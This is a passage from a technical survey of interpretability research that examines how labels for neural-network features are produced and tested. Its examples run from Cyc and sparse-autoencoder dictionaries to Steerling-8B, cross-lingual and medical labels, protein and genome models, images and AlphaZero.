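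Some researchers may prefer to do without content altogether. Cappelen and Dever consider a view on which we treat a stop sign detector's output as evidence of a stop sign, without supposing that the output means anything. A label would then be a statement about reliability. They doubt that this avoids the difficulty, because we have to know when the detector will remain reliable, and they suspect that a good theory of reliability would come close to being a theory of content. The tree unit supports their view, because we can't know how far to trust it in winter without finding out whether it responds to trees or to green above brown.

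## From single labels to general knowledge

Even a correct label describes only one unit. A network that can answer questions about geography, medicine and law must hold many concepts and some record of how they relate. People tried to write down general knowledge in labelled form long before anyone looked for it inside neural networks. The largest of these attempts has since become part of a proposal for interpreting neural networks.

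### Cyc and the readable side of an interface

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by entering it by hand. Employees have since spent more than 1,000 person-years writing statements, for example that water will fall out of an upside-down cup. They write in a formal language where every term has one meaning. An English word with a dozen senses becomes a dozen separate terms in Cyc, so a friend and a Friend in the Quaker sense have different entries.

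In 2021, Steven Byrnes proposed paying Cyc's owner to release all of this for interpretability research. He pictured a future interpretability tool as an interface between things people can read, which Cyc would supply, and a network's internal variables. In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he extended the idea to any open collection of clearly labeled knowledge. He also suggested a separate project to build a tool that matches the entries to a language model's variables. The match could be fuzzy, with one entry matching several variables and vice versa.

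Researchers can also use such a collection to check the labels. Once they have linked Cyc's terms to a network's features, they can test whether the network represents Cyc's statements about those terms as true. If it represents them all as true, the links are probably right. If it represents many statements in one area as false, the researchers should look for mistakes there.

Suppose four features are labeled "Paris", "France", "Rome" and "Italy", and the only statements available to check them are that Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy. If the labels "Paris" and "Rome" are swapped, both statements fail. But if "France" and "Italy" are swapped as well, both statements hold again, although all four labels are wrong. A third statement, that France borders Spain, would expose the error, provided the feature for Spain has the right label. The more statements connect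 each term to others, the fewer wrong assignments can pass, so millions of statements are much more useful here than a list of terms.

Byrnes didn't specify how to test the statements on the network. The test has to involve the labelled features, because a language model asked in English whether Paris is the capital of France would answer correctly however badly anyone had labelled its features. Researchers could, for example, turn off the feature labelled "France", turn on the one labelled "Italy", and see whether the model's answer to a question about the country's capital changes from Paris to Rome. Even then, a failure could mean that a label is wrong, or that the model or Cyc is mistaken about the world.

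The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Cyc was probably not worth buying. Byrnes had put its annual revenue at about $5 million. At five times that, Cyc would cost about $25 million, and Gwern thought researchers could do a lot with existing language models for that much. As evidence, Gwern cited 2021 work by West and colleagues, who had used a language model to generate common-sense knowledge. Byrnes was happy for machines to produce the knowledge but didn't see how it would come with clear, unambiguous labels, which he called the key ingredient. He had assumed people would need to write hundreds of thousands of these labels.

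In January 2026, Byrnes added a note to his proposal calling it terribly outdated and pointing to a revised version. In the revision, he says he has no special attachment to Cyc and would choose machine learning if it can do the job better and more cheaply. He gives the project three stars out of five. He thinks there may be a 50% chance that the builders of advanced AI would ignore even an excellent collection, or would find it little more useful than a mediocre one. His main argument for the project is now that a large readable collection would help people make sense of future systems, which he expects to hold terabytes of knowledge, including concepts that no human has thought of. The collection would help least with those new concepts because it would have no entries for them.

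### The cost of labels and of pairs

The work put into Cyc also offers a comparison for manual labelling. If a person needed five minutes to label each feature in a dictionary of ten million, the work would take about 833,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 417 person-years, less than half of what people have put into Cyc. At 30 seconds per feature, the pace of the crowdworkers who described image units for Hernandez and colleagues, it would take about 42 person-years. Labelling one large dictionary by hand is therefore expensive but possible. However, these estimates exclude time for testing the labels, and a new dictionary would need new ones.

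Paulo and colleagues consider it infeasible to label millions of features by hand, and automation is far cheaper. At 0.6 to 0.7 cents per feature, their detection test would cost $60,000 to $70,000 for ten million labels, not including the cost of writing them. Labelling that many features by hand would take 417 person-years, which would cost about $21 million at $50,000 per person-year. Even McCann's discrimination score, which takes about 32 times as much computation as detection, would cost about $2 million.

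Relations are another matter, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features form

10,000,000 × 9,999,999 / 2 ≈ 50 trillion pairs.

Checking every pair by hand, at five minutes each, would take about two billion person-years. If a model could check each pair for the price of one detection test, the total cost would be at least $300 billion, for only one question per pair. This estimate also counts "Paris and France" and "France and Paris" as one pair, although the order matters for a relation such as "is the capital of".

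Most of these pairs probably don't matter. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and 300 features form 44,850 pairs. If activity were spread evenly over all 50 trillion pairs, each pair would be active about once in a billion tokens. Real features cluster by topic, so some pairs occur often and most almost never do. Researchers could begin with the common pairs, but they would miss features that interact across tokens, such as a name in one sentence and a pronoun in the next, and combinations that matter only in rare situations.

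### How much a large dictionary covered

These sums depend on every concept having a feature to label. Templeton and colleagues tested whether this is true in 2024 on Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. To find a feature for the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, they gave Sonnet a phrase that named him and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation for each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. "Mid-20th-century physicists" did not count, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just enough.

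The largest dictionary lacked features for about 40% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many of them. The team tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

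A concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working items in the dictionary. Items that never activate don't count as working, and the larger dictionaries had far more of them. The last column of the table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

| Items in the dictionary | Never active in ten million tokens | Working items | Even chance of a feature at roughly |
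|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 mention per million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore increased its coverage only about elevenfold. Better training could reduce the number of dead items, but rare concepts would still take a lot of training to learn. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of features.

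The frequency counts are rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The experiment also can't show whether a feature is missing because the dictionary had too few examples to learn from or because Sonnet itself represents the concept less distinctly. Sonnet's training data was similar to the dictionary's, so the same concepts were rare in both.

A reconstruction can contain information even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone who reads the labels one at a time could easily overlook this.

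Up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activity isn't captured by any item in the dictionary, so it has no label. That percentage isn't a share of Sonnet's knowledge, because a rare fact may account for very little variance, and some of the variance may be noise.

Later work has mostly measured how much activity a method accounts for, rather than how many concepts it covers. Natural language autoencoders similarly leave some activity unaccounted for. Neurons account for all of it but need far more labels per token.

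### Why a list of labels is not yet knowledge

Even a complete dictionary with only true labels would identify a sentence's topics but not its claim about them. A sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France might activate the features "Paris", "France" and "capital city". The same three features could be active on a sentence denying this, or on one about a French visitor to some other capital who misses Paris.

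The form of the dictionary makes this worse. It rebuilds an activation as a sum, and the order of a sum makes no difference:

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog

Here each word stands for a direction. Meng and colleagues trained a verbalizer that described the sum of the love and coffee directions as "love of coffee". The verbalizer had to supply the relation itself, presumably from the general knowledge that coffee is something people love. Recording which item fills which role is called binding.

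Language models can tell the two sentences about the dog apart, so they must represent roles somehow. A model could have separate features for a dog that bites and a dog that is bitten. The labels would then have to name the roles, and the dictionary would need several features for each concept. A transformer can also use position, because it keeps a separate residual stream for each token. A feature for "the one who bites" could be active on "dog" in one sentence and on "man" in the other. In that case, a reader needs to know where each feature is active as well as its label.

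Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that perform addition in computer code. When a program defined "bar" as a function that adds two numbers, the feature was active on "bar", but it was not when "bar" multiplied them. If "bar" merely called a second function, the feature was active on "bar" only when the second function added. When the team increased the feature's activity on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The label "addition" is correct, but only the feature's activity on "bar" records that "bar" adds.

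The fact in that example was in the prompt. Facts learned in training are harder to find because they are in the model's weights. The positions of the dictionary's directions give a few clues. The features closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and one for the Médoc wine region in France is further still. Around an immunology feature, there are groups for particular diseases, for organs with a role in immunity and for techniques such as vaccination, as well as a separate group for legal and social immunity.

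Closeness suggests that two concepts are related but not how. "Paris" would probably be close to "France" whether Paris were the capital or just a large city. Closeness is also symmetric, so it can't represent a relation that runs in one direction.

Following a computation from feature to feature provides better evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone right now, followed by "John feels". They measured how much each active feature favoured the continuation "sad" over "happy". The top two were a feature for wanting to be alone, active from the word "alone" onwards, and a feature for sadness, active on "John feels". Together, their labels suggest an inference from what John wants to how he feels. The team learned less from the most active features. Apart from those that respond to the start of the text, these included one for "be" in phrases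 like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

Both features affected the answer, but measuring their effects one at a time doesn't show that the first activated the second. Arora and colleagues came closer to showing such a relation. In their neuron circuits for finding state capitals, changing the neurons for one step changed the answer.

To give a general account, researchers would have to repeat this across many prompts. The relation "is the capital of" applies to nearly two hundred countries. To show that a network has learned one relation rather than a separate association for each country, they would need to find the same units carrying it in most cases. They can't reliably read relations from the weights alone, because a strong link may be interference. Cyc's statements could help, because they list the relations to look for and the pairs of terms each should connect.

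### A model with named concepts built in

Researchers can also fix the list of concepts first and then train a network to use it. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, released in February 2026. According to the company's release post, *Steerling-8B*, the model's final representation consists of about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder.

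Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain where the names came from. A language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with phrases describing its subject, purpose and style, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. The language model scored each cluster for coherence, which eliminated about 17,000, and wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. The team then merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts, and another model labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with them.

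This collection, called Atlas, partly answers Byrnes's doubt about whether machine-made knowledge could come with clear labels. Every concept has a description and a list of characteristic words, which help separate the senses of an ambiguous name. But Atlas relates concepts only through their places in a library classification. It can show that a concept belongs to geometry, but it contains no statements like Cyc's, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

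The team tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw the words that were unusually common in its passages. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, raters then scored several possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them:

| Name | Average score for fit |
|---|---|
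| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by a person | 3.50 |
| Belonging to a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Belonging to a nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did well, but the raters checked only about one concept in a thousand. They also judged only whether a name fitted some words from the text. Whether a part of Steerling stands for the concept depends on training.

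### How Steerling uses the names

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. After its last layer, a concept module rebuilds the activation as

k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + ε

Each K is the direction of a named concept and each U the direction of an unnamed one. The strengths k and u are between 0 and 1, and ε is the remainder not explained by the concepts. The model's score for each possible output token is a dot product with this sum, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus one from the remainder. If the direction for "Mediterranean cuisine" adds 4 to the score for "olive" at full strength, it adds 2 at strength 0.5. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a token.

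Training has to connect each K to its name. The labels cover whole passages, so they don't show which word expresses the concept. From the strengths k at the hidden tokens of a passage, the team therefore calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)…

If the tokens in a passage have strengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the figure for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84. Training raises this figure for passages that have the label and lowers it for the rest. One strong token is enough to make the figure high, and the model learns which token that should be. Other parts of the loss train the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, without duplicating them.

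The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on the random seed. Models trained on Atlas avoid this weakness because they all have the same list of named concepts. However, a named direction may still carry information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. Its label would be incomplete even if its contribution to the output were calculated correctly. As a partial check, they had a language model rate how well the names matched the tokens that their directions promote, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

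### The unnamed part

About three quarters of Steerling's concepts are unnamed and have to be labelled after training, like the features of any other network. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) labels them using the tokens that each direction promotes. It reports concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, typing errors and damaged Unicode text. Atlas missed some of these, which is unsurprising because it was built mainly from the subjects of passages.

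Guide Labs also compared the quality of the named and unnamed concepts. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, most named concepts scored around 0.35–0.45 and most unnamed ones around 0.20–0.30. A language model rated both groups at about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness. These ratings are weaker evidence, because the language model was given the assigned labels along with the tokens, and a plausible label can make a loose collection of words look more orderly.

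It would be useful to know how much of Steerling's output depends on the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of it, but this figure combines both groups:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

If the named concepts add 1 point to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the formula gives 7/8, or 87.5%, although the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. It would give the same result if the named concepts added 6 points and the unnamed ones 1. The formula also ignores signs, so contributions that cancel out still count in full. The 87.6% therefore limits the size of the remainder but gives little indication of how much of the output people can read from the names.

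*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, raises a different objection, that training the activations to match labels might make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since the model calculates its scores from them. But the concept module comes after all the transformer layers. By the time a concept for European cities becomes active, the earlier layers may already have determined that the answer is Paris, and the list of concepts doesn't show how. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't make the whole network understandable.

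An experiment by the same team supports this concern. They added the directions of named concepts to the activations in Steerling's earlier layers, to see whether it would write about those concepts. After the main training run, the method often worked, but it made the text considerably less fluent, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included such changes. Results improved after they added a short training phase that did include them. So a direction that has an exact effect at the output doesn't automatically have the same meaning in earlier layers.

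*Interpretability without actionability*, an outside study from 2026, tested methods that use internal representations to correct the errors of Steerling and an ordinary language model, and concluded that they could not correct them. The study wrongly describes all 33,732 of Steerling's named concepts as medical, when Atlas assigns only about 2,700 of them (8%) to medicine.

Building in concepts appears to reduce performance only modestly, though the effect is hard to isolate. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, and the module made only a small difference to how performance improved with more computation.

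A larger Atlas could name more concepts, but it would not supply the missing relations. Steerling also combines its concepts by adding them. A concept for European capitals would raise the scores of both "Paris" and "Rome", so something else has to raise "Paris" above "Rome" when the question is about France. If a named concept for France does this, a reader can see that two relevant topics led to the answer, but the fact that Paris is the capital of France is still somewhere in the weights, without a label.

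## Whether labels hold on other data and in specialist fields

Steerling's concepts and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet got their labels from general text. A label based on general text can fail on other material, such as hostile prompts or text in another language, even though the network hasn't changed. In specialist fields, the labeller may also have no everyday words for what a feature responds to. For example, few people could look at several stretches of DNA and name what they have in common.

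### One unit, three subjects

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave an early warning that labels may not hold on other data. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older Google language model. For each sentence, they took the final-layer activation at a special token that people often use to represent the whole sentence. This activation has 768 entries, which they called neurons.

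Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In novels, they described characters taking a document or a business card out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who looked at only one collection could have confidently written a label that was wrong for the other two.

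Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top-activating examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has only two entries and we want to label the first. On Quora, questions about songs have activations near (3, 9) and questions about mathematics near (1, 8). In the novels, sentences about pockets are near (4, 1) and sentences about weather near (2, 0). If we sort by the first entry, the questions about songs come first on Quora and the sentences about pockets come first in the novels, although the two groups are far apart. Each list seems to share a theme because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest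 along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Random directions gave patterns in 82% of sets, slightly more often than neurons did.

Some meanings did carry over. In 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word showed a steady trend, becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of pairs had the same trend in both, whereas unrelated trends would agree in about 3%.

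The result is weaker evidence about neurons than its wording suggests. The 768 entries belong to the residual stream, not to the MLP blocks that contain the neurons Cammarata and others defended in 2026, so it isn't surprising that they behaved like random directions. But the warning about top-activating examples applies to any unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets, and it helps to examine each dataset separately. In 62% of their comparisons, the ranges of the ten highest activations in the two datasets did not overlap, so a combined list would have hidden one of the patterns.

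### Stranger text

In November 2026, testingthewaters made a related objection to Goodfire's results on neurons. People study the inside of networks partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a label has to hold on unfamiliar text as well as on typical documents. The post proposes five kinds of test material:

- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process
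- nonsense made of random words
- "glitch" tokens and phrases that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

It also suggests asking whether an explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than we would learn by reading the prompt.

The post reports no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence rather than an error. Tigges and colleagues had a model write new text that activated neurons very strongly, but the model wrote that text to fit the descriptions. Some failures on the five kinds of material would matter more than others. The "Colorado" label is almost as useful if the neuron is also active on a string of random words, but a feature for harmful requests that is inactive during a jailbreak misses a case it is needed to detect.

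There is reason to expect some labels on dictionary features to fail on new data, because the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the training activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this guarantees nothing about other data. A low rate of false alarms isn't enough to show that a label holds, since a feature may correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar material yet be unreliable on its own concept. A feature that appears to detect a new concept may cover only part of it.

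Labels for a larger model's features don't necessarily hold up better on other data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared dictionaries for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using labels based on chat conversations. The larger model's labels were more accurate on data resembling those conversations, but about as accurate as the smaller model's on other data.

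### The same sentence in another script

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how labels transfer. It uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without loss, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and a dictionary for each layer of Gemma 3 27B. The test covered features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions.

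| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne's main finding is that features fail to activate on Serbian up to four times as often as on reworded English. This comparison favours English, because the test included only features that were active on both an English version and a Russian version. At layer 53, features fail on Serbian about twice as often as on Russian, which had the same advantage. Karne also recorded only the features active on a sentence's last token, and a translation may end with a different word.

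Neither problem affects the comparison between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, because Karne chose the features without using either version and both versions end with the same word. At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on Latin text, while at layer 16 the rates were almost the same. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but active on the other three versions.

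Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of writing the model saw less often in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for under 0.3%. Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but three languages are too few to establish it. The model may also represent the subject through a broader feature, but the experiment didn't test for this.

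Labels from two language models gave nearly identical results, so better wording alone would not help, because the features respond unevenly across languages. A more accurate label would have to state which languages it was tested in, or the labeller would have to include examples from several languages. When Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature in several languages, they reported only its average activation, which doesn't show how often the feature fails to activate.

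### Medical text

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested whether labels hold across different collections of medical text. They studied search systems that turn each question or passage into a single vector and match medical questions to relevant passages. They trained a dictionary of 3,072 items, with 64 active at a time, on vectors from one collection, CURE.

MedGemma, a small medical language model, wrote each feature's label after reading the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, along with two passages that didn't activate it. The same model then tested the labels by using them to estimate how likely each feature was to be active on new text. The correlation between these estimates and the features' actual activity was 0.44 on CURE and, with the labels unchanged, between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. The labels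 therefore kept some of their modest predictive value. A list of the most distinctive words in the activating texts did as well as MedGemma's label on CURE and nearly as well or slightly better on the other collections.

Five medical experts did the same task by hand for 30 features, with 15 passages that activated the feature in question and 15 that didn't. They rated each passage from 1 (definitely not active) to 4 (definitely active). Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the features' actual activity, and they classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, they judged a feature inactive when the passage had activated it.

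Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the best automated scores, about the top 2% of the dictionary, so these results don't describe a typical feature. The 0.81 and 0.44 figures come from different sets of features, so the gap between them doesn't show that doctors use labels better than MedGemma does. With only 30 passages, the experts' true accuracy on the best features could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The experiment does show that the best machine-written labels make sense to people who know the field.

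One label from the same study is less successful. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the active features include "quality of life", "kidney stones" and "pandemic impact", though the question doesn't mention a pandemic. Perhaps the third feature responds to the impact of any health problem, and its strongest examples in CURE happened to be about COVID-19. If so, this is the same error as labelling neuron 221 from Quora alone.

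### Proteins

Features of protein models are harder to label from examples than features of medical text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, and even a specialist can rarely tell from the letters what a stretch of it does. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) therefore took its first labels from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked the known parts of proteins. It matched features of the protein language model ESM-2 to 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, much as Network Dissection matched units to outlined objects.

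They measured each match with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's active positions that have the annotation) with recall (the share of annotated cases that the feature finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The usual version of this score is low for many good features. One feature is active at exactly two positions in the working section, or domain, of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. Its precision is 1, but because the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, its recall is 0.011 and its F1 score is 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. The feature is active in all 45 domains in the test set, so its recall and F1 score are both 1. This method no longer penalizes the feature for covering only a small part of each domain, but the resulting label is much broader than what the feature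 responds to.

The 10,240 features in each layer and 433 concepts form about 4.4 million possible pairs, so some would match by chance. Simon and Zou counted a match only if its F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. The best layer had 2,548 matches, though one feature can match several concepts. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and overall the database supplied labels for fewer than 20% of features.

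They also scored the 320 individual entries of ESM-2's activations, which they call neurons. At most 46 of these (14%) matched any concept, covering 15 concepts. The dictionary has more matches partly because it is 32 times larger, but its wider range of concepts is more impressive than the higher count.

Shuffling the weights of ESM-2 gave a clearer control result than Heap and colleagues' random language models. Dictionaries trained on the shuffled model had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the biological concepts. A binding site involves more than the identity of one amino acid, so a random network is much less likely to pass the test.

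More concepts have matching features in larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the same approach with 476 concepts. Dictionaries for the smallest ESM-2 model, which Simon and Zou had used, matched 72 or 95 concepts, depending on the design. Dictionaries for the 3-billion-parameter version matched 233, or 49%. But these larger-model dictionaries had 20,480 features and at most 2,677 matches, so at least 87% of their features matched no concept.

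A label that matches one feature well may also match others. In InterPLM, three features matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins, so a list of labels would give all three the same name. One responds almost only to that family and has an F1 score of 0.998. The other two also respond to barrels in other proteins and have F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611.

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features that the Swiss-Prot database didn't cover. For each of 1,200 features, including some that did match the database, the model read about proteins that activated the feature to different degrees and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot was only weakly related to how well its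 description predicted activation.

This is encouraging, but the test isn't independent of the database. Claude made its predictions from each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, so a description could succeed only if it referred to things in the entries. An unmatched feature can also stand for something familiar that Swiss-Prot doesn't mark. One such feature responds to a spiral structure that biologists know, called a hexapeptide beta helix, and its description predicted activation less well than the other two that Simon and Zou present.

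### Genomes

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, reads DNA one letter at a time. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025) describes training a dictionary on one layer of the model and matching its features to known biological concepts using Simon and Zou's score. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the main paper on the model, reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for parts of protein structure, and for prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome.

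*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested Evo 2 on 55 concepts from the human genome. Dictionary features did better than the model's raw activations on 42 of them and reached an F1 score above 0.7 on 26. Training the dictionary on several species and on longer stretches of DNA made it better at recovering features of the human genome.

An outside team has tested the prophage feature unusually thoroughly. Evo 2's developers had found it active on known prophages in the bacterium *E. coli*. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections, and stayed active when the developers scrambled those pieces. They concluded that the model associates the storage sites with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. However, the scrambled pieces were no longer viral DNA, so the label "viral DNA" is not quite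 accurate.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) then ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly in the wrong places. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The feature averaged 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The label "prophage" is therefore broadly right, but checking it only in *E. coli* would not have shown which other genomes it would work in.

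Some of the apparent errors may come from gaps in the reference data. The models that Lindsey and colleagues tested flagged 305 regions with no recorded prophage. After examining the genes in each region, the team judged 22 as likely prophages and another 92 as possible ones. Most of the rest had only a weak viral signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. This review relied on known genes, not laboratory experiments, and didn't test the prophage feature itself.

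### Images in which things occur together

With images, the labeller usually has plenty of words but may choose the wrong one. If a neuron responds to boxes, a labeller who sees only its top-activating pictures may label it "cat", because cats often sit in cardboard boxes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a neuron for spiderwebs that gets the label "spider".

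Their remedy extends contrastive prompts from text to pictures. The near miss for a cat in a box might be a cat without one. A model that can read images proposes labels from the two sets, and a second step chooses among the proposals. It uses a model like CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors that point in similar directions when they match. If p is the vector for a top picture and q the one for its near miss, both of length 1, the method replaces p with

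p − γ (p · q) q

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the shared content it removes.

Suppose the direction for "box" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cat" is (0, 1). A picture of a cat in a box has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and its near miss, a cat on its own, has (0, 1). Before the correction, "cat" scores 0.8 and "box" scores 0.6. With γ = 1, the corrected vector is (0.6, 0), so "box" scores higher. γ is adjustable because the correction can go too far when the two concepts overlap. The direction for "spiderweb" probably lies partly along the one for "spider", so removing everything about spiders also removes some of what makes a web recognisable.

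Bouanani and colleagues report that near misses made labels more specific and more faithful, including for a model that classifies skin lesions. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They labelled features of models for artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite images, then had a language model that can read images run a detection test on each label. The table shows the average F1 scores for different kinds of comparison pictures. Guessing would give about 50%.

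| Comparison pictures | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real pictures (better of two methods) | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated pairs that differ in the feature | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Comparing with similar real pictures produced worse labels than making no comparison. Meissen and colleagues think this is because real pictures that differ in only one respect are rare. The labels may also have been more precise in ways their test couldn't measure, because the judge didn't specifically have to distinguish near misses, such as a cat without a box, and these may never have appeared.

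Generated pairs helped with faces, where an image model can remove glasses and leave the rest alone. They did harm on the other two kinds of image, where features often describe the whole picture. For example, if a satellite image shows open water, it is hard to say what should replace the water when it is removed.

The strongest examples were also misleading in the specialist images. One feature seemed to respond to tissue that had taken up too little dye, but its highest activations may come from empty slides, which also contain little dye. A labeller who saw only those slides would miss the medical meaning. Labels for tissue and satellite images were best when the examples came from a wider range of activations. GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged these labels, with no pathologist involved, so the scores measure whether a language model can use a label consistently, not whether a specialist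 would accept it.

### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. Human players named these concepts, and researchers check each name against positions where the concept is known to apply.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts, represented as directions that account for the plans it chooses. They preferred directions with few non-zero entries. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones, and if it was teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept could learn it from examples and do better at a related task.

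For each concept that passed, they showed four top grandmasters positions where it mattered, along with AlphaZero's moves. They did not try to name the concepts, whereas Hewitt and colleagues later proposed coining new words. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare to regroup on the other side. After studying such examples, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

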